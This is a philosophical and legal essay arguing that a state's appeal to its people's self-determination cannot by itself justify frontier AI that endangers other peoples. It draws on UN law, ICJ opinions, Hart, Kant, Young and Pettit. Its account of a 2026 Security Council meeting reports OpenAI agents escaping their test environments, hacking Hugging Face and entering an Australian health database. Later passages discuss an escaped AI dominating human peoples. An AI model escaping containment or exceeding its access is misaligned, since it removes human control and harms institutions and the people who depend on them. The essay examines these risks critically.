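# Self-determination of affected peoples as an argument against imposing AI risk unilaterally

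## The right of peoples to self-determination

Self-determination is the right of a people to decide its political status and to pursue its economic, social and cultural development. The idea entered world politics during the First World War, when the American president Woodrow Wilson took it up, and it became a rule of international law after 1945, mostly through the break-up of the European colonial empires. Political philosophers have separately debated why a people should have this right.

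A state that builds frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) can defend its programme by invoking its people's right to choose their own future, including one with advanced AI. Every other people can claim the same right. If the programme could end or remake their societies, it seems to infringe the right that the developer state relies on. This reply is the symmetry argument, and its force depends on what the right protects and who holds it.

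### The texts

The international lawyer Klabbers (2019) recounts in *Shrinking Self-determination* that Wilson became less supportive of self-determination at Versailles, when an Irish delegation asked him to back independence from Britain, his ally. Article 1(2) of the 1945 United Nations Charter lists, among the organisation's purposes, friendly relations "based on respect for the principle of equal rights and self-determination of peoples". Klabbers calls this wording hortatory and contrasts it with Article 73, which obliged states that ran colonies to develop self-government there.

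The wording that lawyers quote today came fifteen years later, in the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* (1960), usually cited as resolution 1514. Under the declaration, all peoples have the right to self-determination, which entitles them to "freely determine their political status" and freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development. The United Nations' *Declaration on Granting Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples*, a yearbook chapter on the debate, lists 43 African and Asian sponsors and a vote of 89 to 0, with 9 abstentions. During the debate, Britain, Australia and New Zealand defended colonial rule as a necessary transitional phase, while the Soviet Union wanted every colony independent by the end of 1961. The sponsors addressed the transitional argument in paragraph 3 of the declaration, which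 says that a people's lack of political, economic, social or educational preparedness should never serve as a pretext for delaying its independence. A people's choices therefore count whatever its level of development.

General Assembly resolutions do not bind states in the way treaties do. But the International Court of Justice's *Separation of the Chagos (Advisory Opinion)* (2019) held that resolution 1514 declared a rule of customary law, which arises when states follow a practice and accept it as obligatory. It noted that no state taking part in the vote had contested the existence of the right to self-determination.

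The two United Nations human rights covenants of 1966, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights, put the right into treaty law in an identical Article 1. Its first paragraph repeats the 1960 formula. Its second lets peoples dispose freely of their natural wealth and adds that "in no case may a people be deprived of its own means of subsistence". Its third requires the parties to promote and respect the right. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the civil and political covenant, read the third paragraph broadly in *General Comment 12* (1984). The Committee said that a state has obligations towards all peoples who have been unable to exercise the right or have lost the possibility of doing so, whether or not they depend on that state. It said that states must also refrain from interfering in other states' internal affairs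 in ways that impair the exercise of the right.

The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations and Co-operation* (resolution 2625), adopted by consensus in 1970, contains the widest statement of the duty. It says that peoples have the right to determine their status "without external interference" and that "every State has the duty to respect this right", so the duty extends well beyond colonial powers. The Declaration specifically prohibits force, coercion, intervention and action "aimed at" breaking up another country. A programme that a state runs at home and does not direct at any other country fits most naturally under the general duty of respect, which the Declaration does not define.

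### Who counts as a people

It also left "people" undefined, as did the Charter and the covenants. The British constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings made the standard complaint in the 1950s: "the people cannot decide until somebody decides who are the people".

During decolonisation the United Nations mostly avoided the problem of defining a people by defining territories instead. Under resolution 1541, which the General Assembly adopted the day after resolution 1514, a colony was a territory geographically separate from the country that administered it and distinct from it in ethnicity or culture. Its inhabitants held the right over the territory as a whole. The Assembly still had to use judgment. The International Court of Justice recalled in its Chagos opinion that the Assembly had sometimes not consulted a territory's inhabitants, in some cases because it considered that they were not a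 people.

The Chagos case shows how hard governments work to avoid deciding who counts as a people. Britain had removed the islanders from their archipelago in the Indian Ocean, and they could be seen as a people of their own or as part of the people of Mauritius. Klabbers notes that the Assembly avoided this question by asking the Court whether Britain had lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius.

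Outside the colonial setting, there is even less guidance on what counts as a people. In its 1998 opinion on the secession of Quebec, the Supreme Court of Canada accepted that a people may be only part of a state's population, but it answered the questions before it without deciding whether Quebecers were a people. Indigenous peoples also hold a right of self-determination under the 2007 United Nations declaration on their rights. The Sámi, for example, live across Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia and have no state of their own. Here, "a people" means the collective that holds the right, which is often but not always the population of a state.

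The distinction is easy to miss because states have a similar right. In resolution 2625, the UN General Assembly also affirmed that every state may choose its political, economic, social and cultural systems without interference by another state. A government that invokes its people's self-determination to defend an AI programme may be relying on this right of the state instead, though the two rights usually support the same conclusion.

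Indonesia occupied East Timor, a Portuguese colony, in 1975. Australia later signed a treaty with Indonesia to exploit the seabed between Australia and East Timor, and Portugal took Australia to the International Court of Justice. An individual opinion attached to the judgment described the people of East Timor as a "third party". Neither state had sought their consent, whether to the treaty or to the lawsuit. The states were litigating over the right to self-determination, which belonged to none of them, and this raises the separate problem of who may speak for a people.

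### Internal and external self-determination

Lawyers divide the right into an external and an internal side. The external side concerns a people's relation to the rest of the world, above all its freedom from foreign rule. Resolution 1541 offered colonies independence, free association with another state or integration into one, and resolution 2625 added any other status that a people freely chooses. The internal side concerns whether the members of a people have a real say, within a state, over their government and the direction their society takes. As evidence of this, the Human Rights Committee asks states to describe the constitutional and political processes that allow the exercise of the right in practice.

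Most of the legal disputes have been about secession. The Supreme Court of Canada held that a people normally exercises its right to self-determination within an existing state, and that a right to secede unilaterally could arise only in extreme cases. Resolution 2625 contains a similar compromise. Its provisions on self-determination do not authorise anyone to break up a state that respects the principle and whose government represents the whole people of the territory, without distinction of race, creed or colour.

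An affected people, meaning a people outside the developer state whose society the programme could end or remake, will seldom want to secede, and most such peoples already have a state. The texts suggest that they keep the right to self-determination after independence, in addition to the ordinary rights of states, since the texts give the right to "all peoples" and include a continuing freedom to pursue development. *Separate opinion of Judge Cleveland*, written for the Court's 2024 proceedings on the Occupied Palestinian Territory, offers some support. It maintains that the people of Israel, as well as the Palestinians, have a right to self-determination, and that violent attacks on Israel and its people violate it. Since Israel has been a state since 1948, this reasoning implies that the right still protects a people's independence after they have gained it. However, this is only one judge's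 opinion, and the attacks it describes are deliberate.

### How strong the obligation is

In its 1995 East Timor judgment, the International Court of Justice described as "irreproachable" Portugal's claim that the right to self-determination has an *erga omnes* character. States owe such an obligation to the whole international community, so even a state that has suffered no injury has a legal interest in its observance. Portugal still lost the case. According to the United Nations' summary of the judgment, *Case Concerning East Timor*, the Court would have had to rule on Indonesia's entry into the territory, and Indonesia had not consented to its jurisdiction. The Court needed that consent even though the obligation was owed to all states.

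The International Court of Justice went further on the Chagos Archipelago. Britain had split the archipelago from Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritian independence, and leased its largest island, Diego Garcia, to the United States for a military base. Britain's main substantive defence was that Mauritian representatives had agreed. The Court gave the agreement no weight because Mauritius was then a colony under the authority of Britain, the other party to the agreement. Detaching part of such a territory required the "free and genuine" will of its people, and the judges found that this had not been expressed. They advised, by thirteen votes to one, that Britain must end its administration of the archipelago as rapidly as possible and that all United Nations members must cooperate in completing the decolonisation.

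The point about consent could apply to AI risk, since agreement means little when the party that benefits also controls the party that agrees. The rest of the opinion is harder to apply because the judges acknowledged that self-determination has "a broad scope of application" but confined themselves to decolonisation. Klabbers thinks they did this deliberately, to give the right firm content for colonies while discouraging Catalans, Scots and others from relying on it. He sees a narrow exception for gross oppression. Otherwise, he reads self-determination as mostly a right to be heard and taken seriously when one's fate is affected. If he is correct, an affected people could demand a hearing from a developer state but would struggle to establish a right of veto.

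In July 2024 the Court raised the right's legal rank again, declaring in its opinion on the Occupied Palestinian Territory that self-determination is a peremptory norm in cases of foreign occupation. States may not set aside a peremptory norm, even by treaty. Cleveland observes that the Court had never said this before and did not explain what it meant by "cases of foreign occupation such as the present case". She would limit the finding to alien subjugation and foreign domination. *Separate opinion of Judge Gómez Robledo* (2024) also extends it from unlawful occupation to foreign domination, based on resolution 1514.

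In 2019, Klabbers had already given a reason for caution about going further. Nobody can think of an excuse for genocide or slavery, but it is easy to think of reasons to limit self-determination, because one people's exercise of it may undermine another's. An absolute rule works when one side is an occupier with no claim to be there, but much less well when both sides invoke the same right.

The 2024 opinion is more helpful on what the right contains. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *The ICJ’s Historic Nod to Self-Determination and Climate Change Impacts* (2025), the Court included territorial integrity, permanent sovereignty over natural resources, the free pursuit of development, and protection "against acts aimed at dispersing the population and undermining its integrity as a people". Damage to a people as a people can thus count separately from the loss of its land, although the phrase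 again refers to acts aimed at causing that damage.

The law of self-determination grew out of decolonisation and occupation. The cases on East Timor, Chagos and the Palestinian territory all involved a foreign power that had taken or kept land. The main departure from that setting is a short passage in the Court's 2025 climate opinion, which links rising seas to the exercise of the right. None of these rulings concerns a technology that one state builds at home and that affects everyone else. The right is also hard to enforce. *Self Determination in Article 1 as Claimable Right* notes that few human rights treaties contain it and that complaints procedures offer only a limited way to claim it.

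### Why a people's choice matters

Whether the right to self-determination applies beyond colonialism depends partly on what made colonialism wrong, and philosophical accounts of the right give different answers. If the wrong was only that foreign officials and soldiers held territory, a foreign AI programme is a different kind of problem. The resemblance is closer if the wrong was that outsiders decided a people's future.

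In "National Self-Determination" (1990), Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz base the case for self-determination on the well-being of individuals. They argue that people do well largely by succeeding at worthwhile pursuits, and that their culture shapes which pursuits, such as a profession or a form of family life, are open to them. Margalit and Raz call the groups that share such cultures "encompassing groups". Members grow up in them, recognise one another as members and belong without having to earn membership. If the group decays, or others treat it with contempt, its members have fewer options and their self-respect suffers. Self-government helps to prevent this, and the members are usually the best judges of whether they need it.

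On this view, outsiders who decide a people's future harm it through the effects on its culture and standing. That fits the fear of a society remade from abroad, for instance if foreign AI systems made pointless the work around which a community had organised its life. It fits less well with the complaint that the people were not consulted. Margalit and Raz would have little to object to if outsiders decided and the group went on flourishing with its dignity intact. The right they defend also has conditions. A group that sets up its own state must respect the basic interests of the inhabitants and take measures against grave harm to the just interests of other countries. A developer state that relied on their justification would have to accept a similar limit on its own freedom.

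In "The Value of Self-Determination" (2016) and her book *Territorial Sovereignty* (2019), Anna Stilz argues that citizens have an interest in seeing the institutions that rule them as their own work, the product of a shared will to cooperate and of their own priorities. Suppose a foreign power annexes a country and then governs it well, protecting everyone's rights and running decent courts and schools. Stilz thinks the inhabitants would have a continuing complaint, beyond the annexation itself, because even good laws would be the foreign ruler's work rather than their own.

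So for Stilz, a foreign programme that made a people richer and healthier could still wrong them if it settled questions that were theirs to settle. Her account supports the symmetry argument more strongly than the others discussed here, because it holds even if everyone will be better off, which is the developer state's most likely reply. Its weak point is its reliance on a shared will. No country has one that includes every citizen, and a minority that persistently rejects the common institutions can make the same complaint against its own compatriots. Stilz also requires institutions to meet a minimum standard of basic justice, so a tyrant cannot invoke the right.

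In *On Nationality* (1995), David Miller holds that the right belongs to nations. He defines a nation as people who believe they belong together, with a common history, an attachment to a territory and a distinct public culture, meaning shared understandings of how to conduct their life together. He argues that fellow nationals trust one another enough to sustain things like a welfare state, that a state of their own can protect their public culture, and that people have an interest in shaping their surroundings together. Miller accepts that public cultures change, but he wants the change to come through a nation's own debate. When outsiders decide instead, they damage a connection between generations, because the living can no longer revise what they inherited and pass it on as theirs. Critics reply that national histories are full of myth, which Miller largely concedes, and that many states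 contain several nations or large groups who identify with none.

Under these arguments, foreign influence is not always wrong. American films and Chinese manufacturing have changed public cultures around the world, largely through choices people there made for themselves, and their governments could tax, restrict or subsidise in response. On Stilz's and Miller's reasoning, foreign influence becomes a problem when a society loses that ability to respond. If a technology from abroad changed a society faster than its legislature could act, or in ways no later legislature could undo, its people would have lost part of what the right protects, even if no foreign official had given them an order.

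## The argument in its premises: an equal right on both sides

On 23 September 2026 a developer state defended its AI programme before the UN Security Council in terms close to self-determination. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, had called a ministerial meeting on frontier AI. It was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). One of those risks is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. The members had in mind a case from July, when agents built by the American company OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

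### What the speakers claimed

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke for the United States. He said that Americans' representatives would legislate and regulate for Americans, and told the other governments, "You should do the same for your people." According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, he said that "sovereign nations", responsible companies and "free people who refuse to be ruled by fear" would bring about a prosperous future, and that a global regulator could not. He repeated what President Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier, that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control superintelligence, Trump's preferred word for AI. A News quotes him advising other countries to build "sovereign infrastructure and domestic capacity". He said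 his own government's "primary responsibility" was to make AI benefit American citizens and to safeguard "their liberty and way of life", according to dpa-AFX.

Kratsios traced the authority to regulate to a people and its representatives, and a people's way of life is close to what the UN texts call its economic, social and cultural development. He did not use the word "self-determination" in the remarks that reporters quoted, however, and "sovereign nations" is a term for discussing the rights of states. He claimed nothing for Americans that he denied to anyone else, which makes his defence harder to dismiss than a plain assertion of power.

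Other large powers also accepted the principle of national choice. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that every country has the right to choose AI technologies, products and services, as Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide on the controls that keep AI under human direction, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Fu disagreed with Kratsios about institutions. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with more of a voice for developing countries, and he accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony". Yet the right he asserted was mainly a right to obtain AI from any supplier, presumably including Chinese ones, without having to take sides. A country could exercise that right fully and still have no influence over the risks its suppliers take.

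The experts and executives who briefed the Council were more worried about those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, described a threat that "none can contain alone" and that "does not respect the borders we defend". *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for licensing frontier AI. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said that badly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity and that the problem was too big for any one company to deal with. These are mostly practical reasons for cooperation, and they would lose much of their force if one country could contain the danger alone. People elsewhere could still object that nobody had asked them. Bengio came nearer to this objection when he described the threat as one that "none of its members would choose".

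Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Council that the most important decisions cannot belong to "labs in San Francisco alone" and that "governments accountable to the people they serve" must shape them, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Kratsios could agree with that, since the American government is accountable to Americans. But Altman added that international cooperation would be needed and, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*, that no individual, company or state should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its view of the world on others. This is nearly the complaint of an affected people, but Altman was talking about deliberate imposition, and a people can also lose its future to an accident in somebody else's laboratory.

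### The argument step by step

No published work appears to state the symmetry argument about AI in full, so any numbered version is a reconstruction. In the version below, the equal right to self-determination comes from the UN texts, the defence comes from Kratsios, and the claim of danger comes from Bengio and the company heads. The principle connecting them comes from moral philosophy.

1. Every people has a right to self-determination, and so to author its own future.
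2. All peoples hold this right equally.
3. The developer state justifies its frontier AI programme by appeal to its own people's right.
4. The programme exposes other peoples, who have not agreed to it, to a chance of losing the ability to exercise their right.
5. When everyone holds a right equally, nobody can justify an act by that right alone if the act puts the same right of others at stake.
6. So the right to self-determination cannot by itself justify the programme.

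The second premise concerns equality of standing. Tuvalu's population of about ten thousand holds the right on the same terms as the people of the United States. A developer state also cannot discount other societies' wishes on the ground that they understand too little about AI, because the 1960 declaration on colonial independence rejected the same excuse when colonial powers used it. But peoples with equal standing can have very unequal power. Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, told the Council that the greatest danger lay in the unequal distribution of AI, including between powerful states and the rest of the world. Few of the governments Kratsios addressed could build a frontier system if they wanted to.

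The argument works only against a government that defends its actions by appealing to self-determination. A government can avoid it by claiming instead that AI will benefit everyone, or that a hostile rival will otherwise develop it first. An opponent would need different arguments against those claims.

The factual claim in the fourth premise is the most contestable. If domestic law were enough to protect a people from AI built elsewhere, Kratsios's invitation to other governments would be a good answer to the complaint, since each people could decide about AI for itself and keep it out if it wanted to. But the Kenyan parliament can only restrict which AI products companies sell in Kenya. It has no authority over a data centre in Texas, and a system that escaped from one could do harm in Kenya without being sold there. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed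 that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. This was a very small harm compared with the loss of self-government, but it is hard to see how rules about which AI products Australians may use would have prevented it.

The American government has itself given this premise some support. Trump told the General Assembly that AI would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution". He meant this as a reason to encourage AI, and he mocked warnings that it could "kill us all". But the Industrial Revolution remade many societies that had no part in starting it. Cheap machine-made cloth from Lancashire put Indian hand spinners out of work, and steamships and modern guns helped European armies conquer much of Africa. A state that develops AI and promises a transformation on this scale will struggle to present it as a domestic matter.

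The argument also assumes that a risk of loss can count against a right. The affected peoples have not lost anything yet, and perhaps they never will. If only an actual loss counted, the developer state could say that its programme has so far left every other people's self-determination intact, and the conclusion would not follow.

### Hart and Kant on equal freedom

The fifth premise is that people who rely on an equal right must accept a limit on their own use of it. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended a related idea in "Are There Any Natural Rights?" (1955). He argued that if there are any moral rights at all, there is at least one natural right, "the equal right of all men to be free". Hart reasoned that someone who says "you promised, so I have a right to your help" is offering a moral justification for limiting the other person's freedom. That limit would need no justification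 if the other person had no right to be free. So anyone who claims a right against another person already concedes that the other person also has a right to be free.

A government that invokes its people's right to choose AI is in a similar position. It wants other states to refrain from actions such as pressing for inspections or a binding treaty. On Hart's reasoning, it owes them a justification because they are free too, and it cannot ignore their freedom when its own AI programme puts that freedom at risk.

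Hart also described a weaker kind of right, which would suit the developer state better. Two people see a ten-dollar bill in the road, with no sign of an owner. Each has a right to pick it up, in the sense that neither does wrong by taking it, but neither has a duty to let the other have it, so they may race for it. Trump described AI in much the same way at the General Assembly when he said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. If self-determination were only this kind of liberty, every people would hold it equally, and a people that lost out to a faster one would have no grounds for complaint.

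But a liberty of this kind would not protect the developer state either. Other governments could still obstruct the American programme in any way that was not wrong on other grounds, just as either walker may get to the money first. Kratsios, however, expected other states to respect American decisions about AI, which makes sense only if the right imposes duties on them. Resolution 2625 supports him here because it gives every state a duty to respect the right, but that means the United States has the same duty towards everyone else.

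But Hart's principle does not fit the case perfectly. He held that people may do anything that does not coerce or restrain others and is not "designed to injure" them, and he allowed competition even when it frustrates the losers. No laboratory designs its systems to end foreign societies, so the equal right to be free, as Hart defined it, may not protect people from a danger that the builders did not intend.

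In Immanuel Kant's version the builder's intention matters less. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant held that an action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law, and by freedom he meant independence from being constrained by another's choice. Applying this to the developer state means turning its defence into a rule for everyone: any people may run a programme that could end or remake other societies, provided its own representatives approve. Under this rule each people would keep its future only as long as no other people's programme went badly wrong, so no people would have the independence that made the permission worth having. The weakness in "do the same for your people" is that this rule is unacceptable even though it gives every people the same permission.

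This argument is easy to overstate, because a rule against imposing any risk would leave nobody free to do much. Cars, dams and chemical plants all endanger people who never agreed to them. A Kantian can answer that some risks are an unavoidable part of living alongside others, while a risk to independence is different in kind. That answer is reasonable, but it gives no threshold for when a risk becomes impermissible, and the argument applies to frontier AI only if its danger exceeds such a threshold.

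A second difficulty is that Hart and Kant were defending the freedom of individual persons. A people has no single will, and someone can believe in the equal freedom of individuals while doubting that groups have any freedom to protect. The UN Charter avoids this difficulty by asserting the equal rights of peoples directly. Kant extended part of his reasoning from persons to groups. He wrote that individuals, peoples and states can never be secure from one another while each does "what seems right and good to it", and he thought they had a duty to leave this condition. For states, *Perpetual Peace* (1795) recommends a voluntary federation rather than a world government, so a government could accept Kant's reasoning and still share Kratsios's dislike of a global regulator.

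### How much the argument proves

The six steps establish only that "Our people have chosen this" is not a complete defence. The developer state has to give another reason, such as the benefits of AI or its own security. The argument would rarely apply to decisions such as setting interest rates, though a critic might worry that it covers too much, because many domestic decisions affect foreigners. American interest rates can push Mexico towards a recession, but nobody thinks that the Federal Reserve is infringing Mexican self-determination. Mexico can respond with its own policies, and its people go on governing themselves.

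A stronger conclusion is that the developer state owes affected peoples a say in the programme. This requires the premise that anyone whose right is at stake in a decision is entitled to take part in making it. Political theorists have long discussed a broader version, the all-affected principle, under which everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a share in it. Robert Goodin pointed out in "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007) that this would give virtually everybody a vote on virtually everything, since almost any decision might affect almost anyone. An affected people can avoid this problem by asking to take part only in decisions that might remove its power to decide for itself. Altman's standard also supports this narrower claim. If decisions about AI belong with governments accountable to the people they serve, and the decision could settle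 the future of Kenyans, it is hard to see why the Kenyan government should have no part in it.

Whether affected peoples have had a say depends on what having a say means. In one sense, some had theirs in September. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, told the Council that any technology affecting sovereignty was "squarely within the purview of the Council", as The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports, and the United States was present. But Kratsios also said that dialogue in the Council must not drift towards global governance, so the United States was offering a discussion that could not bind it. Klabbers reads self-determination as a right to be heard and taken seriously, which requires more than this. The developer state would at least have to give its reasons and be willing to change its plans. A veto for affected peoples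 would go much further, and the premise about participation does not by itself require one.

International agreements do not always give affected peoples a say. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that Xi Jinping told Trump in Washington, the day after the Council meeting, that their two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. That week the two countries also reached what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal on AI incidents. The deal may make everyone safer, but it is between the two leading developer states and gives Liberia and Tuvalu no more say than they had before.

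A premise about participation is not enough to support the demand that the programme stop altogether. Supporters of that demand also have to show that exposing other peoples to this risk infringes their right, meaning that it goes against the right, and that nothing justifies the infringement, which would make it a violation. The argument's own principle also counts against the demand. If one people's right cannot by itself justify an act that puts another people's same right at stake, then an affected people's right cannot by itself justify a veto. The veto would settle part of Americans' future from outside, and Americans could make the same complaint.

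The best reply is that the two losses are unequal. If Americans had to postpone frontier AI, they would still elect governments and pass laws, and they could reconsider the question in ten years. A people whose society an AI system had destroyed could do none of this. Someone who accepts this comparison has a reason to think the equal right favours waiting. But the comparison is a judgement about how bad and how likely each loss would be, and equality of rights does not settle that. The comparison also supports a permanent ban less strongly than a pause until the danger has fallen.

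Altman accepts a condition of this type. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he told the Council companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. He also asked for common international standards for assessing risk. Someone would have to apply those standards and decide when the evidence was strong enough. If the developer state does this alone, affected peoples will depend on the judgement of the party that wants to go ahead.

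## What the right protects: freedom from interference or from domination

A people can be subject to a foreign government's judgement even if that government never meddles in its affairs. Whether this wrongs the people depends on whether self-determination protects against interference or against domination. Non-interference requires only that outsiders do not meddle. Non-domination also requires that no outsider has an unchecked power to meddle, even a power it never uses. A laboratory in California that trains a model on its own computers has not meddled in Kenya. If the right protects only against interference, Kenyans have no complaint until the model's effects reach Kenya, when complaining may be too late to help them much.

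The legal texts contain language for both readings. Resolution 2625 rules out external interference, while the 1960 declaration condemns "alien subjugation, domination and exploitation". The drafters did not need to choose between them because colonial governors held power over other peoples and used it every day, so domination and interference occurred together. A foreign AI programme could involve one without the other, and most of the work on distinguishing them comes from political philosophy.

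### Young's two concepts

The American political theorist Iris Marion Young drew this distinction in "Two Concepts of Self-Determination" (2001) and developed it in *Self-determination as non-domination* (2005). Under the non-interference model, a people has sole authority over a sphere of its own, and outsiders stay out of it. Young grants that the model is plausible, because any autonomous group must be able to run its own affairs and challenge others who try to run them. Kratsios's defence of American policy at the Security Council was close to this model.

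Young's main objection is that the model treats peoples as separate, or at least separable. They live next to one another or intermingled, and they share water, labour markets and trade, so what one people does changes what another can do. A stronger people can therefore dominate a weaker one without giving it orders, by setting the conditions under which the weaker one has to act. Young gives the example of the United States and Mexico. She says the US government seldom tries to interfere in Mexico's internal processes, but American government and business still narrow the options of Mexicans and their government, because the two societies are interdependent and very unequal. A single American decision on interest rates may not infringe any right, but on her view the relationship behind it is arguably one of domination.

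She also objects that a rule against outside interference protects governments that dominate minorities or allow men to dominate women. A state could invoke its people's self-determination to block foreign interference while it used AI to watch an ethnic minority.

Young builds her alternative on the claims of Indigenous peoples, which lawyers usually treat as exceptions. Almost none of these peoples want to secede, and most live in small communities scattered among other people. They want authority over land and resources as well as over language and schools, and they often expect the surrounding state to help pay for their institutions. Demanding both autonomy and a subsidy looks contradictory under the non-interference model, but it makes sense if self-determination is a relationship that has to be kept fair. For Young, a self-determining people sets its own ends and pursues them while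 respecting the others it is tied to. Outsiders should normally stay out of its business, but they may interfere when one people would otherwise dominate another.

Young therefore argues that a people must answer to the others its actions affect. Outsiders can claim a right to negotiate about an autonomous people's actions if they believe those actions harm them or "may harm them", and joint bodies of equal members should settle such claims. On this view, a developer state that consulted Kenya about frontier AI would be meeting an obligation. Young's right is somewhat stronger than the right to a serious hearing that Klabbers finds in the law, because the developer state could not end the discussion whenever it liked. But it does not guarantee that Kenya would get the outcome it wanted.

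This argument is somewhat loose, because being affected is much more common than being dominated. Cheap Vietnamese exports may put Italian textile workers out of work, but Vietnam does not dominate Italy. If every adverse effect created a right to negotiate, Young's principle would apply as widely as the all-affected principle. It is most convincing where the effect is serious and power is very unequal. Her cases also mostly concern neighbours on shared land, although she says the conception applies in principle to the whole world. If an escaped AI system could do damage on another continent, distance would not keep societies separate in the way the non-interference model requires.

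### From free persons to free peoples

Young took the idea of non-domination from the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, whose book *Republicanism* (1997) was about individuals. "Republican" here refers to ancient Rome, not the American party. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner were dissatisfied with Isaiah Berlin's account of liberty as the absence of interference. Their standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he pleases. Nobody interferes with the slave, but they deny that he is free because he acts only with the master's permission.

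*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) gives the current version of the definition. Someone interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Someone dominates a choice by having the power to interfere in it more or less at will. An employer who could sack a worker for her political opinions dominates her choice to speak, even if he lets her say what she likes. Having such power amounts to dominating the person only when it extends to the basic liberties, meaning the choices that people in a given society need in order to flourish, such as moving house or associating with others.

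In "A Republican Law of Peoples" (2010), Pettit extended the ideal of non-domination to international relations. He proposed that peoples who already have representative, non-dominating states should ensure that they do not dominate one another and that no multinational or international body dominates them. He also proposed that they help less fortunate peoples reach the same position. In *What is a Free State?*, Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni argue that globalisation releases forms of unchecked power through which other states and non-state actors can dominate a state. Their inclusion of non-state actors is useful here because private companies build most frontier AI.

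A state differs from a slave, so extending the argument from persons to peoples needs a justification. The usual one is a Roman idea, which Meine's *Free States for Free Citizens?* quotes in Skinner's words: "it is only possible to be free in a free state". If a foreign power can overrule a parliament whenever it likes, the citizens who elected that parliament also live by that power's permission. Pettit is willing to assume that the domination of collectives matters only because of how it affects their individual members. An affected people that uses his theory must therefore show how power over its institutions gives outsiders power over its members' lives.

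### Three programmes

Suppose first that a state trains a powerful system and uses it in its own hospitals and tax offices, with no effects abroad. People in other countries have no complaint on the non-interference reading. They have none on the non-domination reading either, provided that something other than the government's goodwill keeps the system at home. If the government could turn it against foreign countries tomorrow and nobody could stop it, people there would be dominated even if it never did so, just as a slave is dominated by a kind master who never uses the whip.

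Suppose that a government acquires a system that can shut down any other country's power grid, banks and armed forces, and sincerely promises never to do this. On the non-interference reading, it infringes nobody's self-determination unless it uses the system or threatens to. On the non-domination reading, it infringes the right of every people within the system's reach, because their independence now lasts only as long as the government allows. A promise is a limit that the government sets for itself, and republican freedom requires independence even from what Pettit calls "the goodwill of others" (quoted in Simpson 2017, *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*). The promise would count for more if outsiders could enforce it, for instance through inspectors with the authority and the means to switch the system off.

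The United States has been able to destroy most countries with nuclear weapons for decades. A republican could accept that this, too, makes other peoples less independent than they should be, but domination comes in degrees. Pettit asks for enough security that people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, not for complete insulation from other people's power. He thinks social norms and the prospect of ostracism can sometimes provide that security. Nuclear powers face a strong norm against using their weapons and, in many cases, the risk of retaliation. A government whose AI could disarm its rivals might have less to fear from either.

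Under Pettit's definition of domination, someone who does not know that they have the means to interfere does not yet have the power to do so. This has the odd consequence that a government whose newest model gave it the means to interfere with everyone would dominate nobody until it learned from test results what the model could do.

The remaining programme is unsafe. Its builders do not want to harm anyone, but their system might escape control and disable institutions abroad. Until it escapes, nobody has interfered with anybody. Even after an escape, whether the builders have interfered is open to dispute, because Pettit reserves "interference" for what an agent does knowingly, while others, such as the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, do not.

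It is surprisingly hard to condemn the unsafe programme as domination on Pettit's theory. Pettit counts it as domination when an existing agent could interfere with someone, but not when such an agent might appear in the future. That second possibility is a danger, which should worry people in proportion to its probability. A model that may one day escape is a danger of this kind, so on Pettit's theory the possibility of its escape is not domination.

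An affected people can best answer by directing the complaint at the developer state. That state exists now, knows what it is doing, and can decide how much danger Kenyans will live with. It can shorten the safety tests or double the size of the next training run without asking them. Even if it always chooses cautiously, they depend on its caution. This answer stretches Pettit's definition, although he counts raising the probability of a harm as one way to replace an option with a worse one. The answer may also apply too widely, because a government that builds a nuclear reactor near a border also decides how much danger its neighbours live with. The complaint must therefore be limited to dangers to self-government itself, much as Pettit's complaint about the domination of persons is limited to their basic liberties.

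Laborde's *Being Free, Feeling Free* (2024) offers another republican account, in which people are unfree if they are subject to a risk of arbitrary interference, and judgements of probability help to determine when that is so. This account fits the unsafe programme better than Pettit's does, but its examples are rogue police officers and sexual harassers, who intend what they do, whereas an accident is unintended.

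If an AI system escaped human control, the system itself might dominate people. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably pursue a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. He uses this definition to decide which groups of people are agents, but it doesn't require an agent to be biological. An AI that met it, knew its own power and could overrule human governments would dominate peoples even if it treated them well. Expecting a benevolent superintelligence to leave everyone better off doesn't answer this objection, because a slave with a kind master is still dominated.

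| Programme | Non-interference | Non-domination |
|---|---|---|
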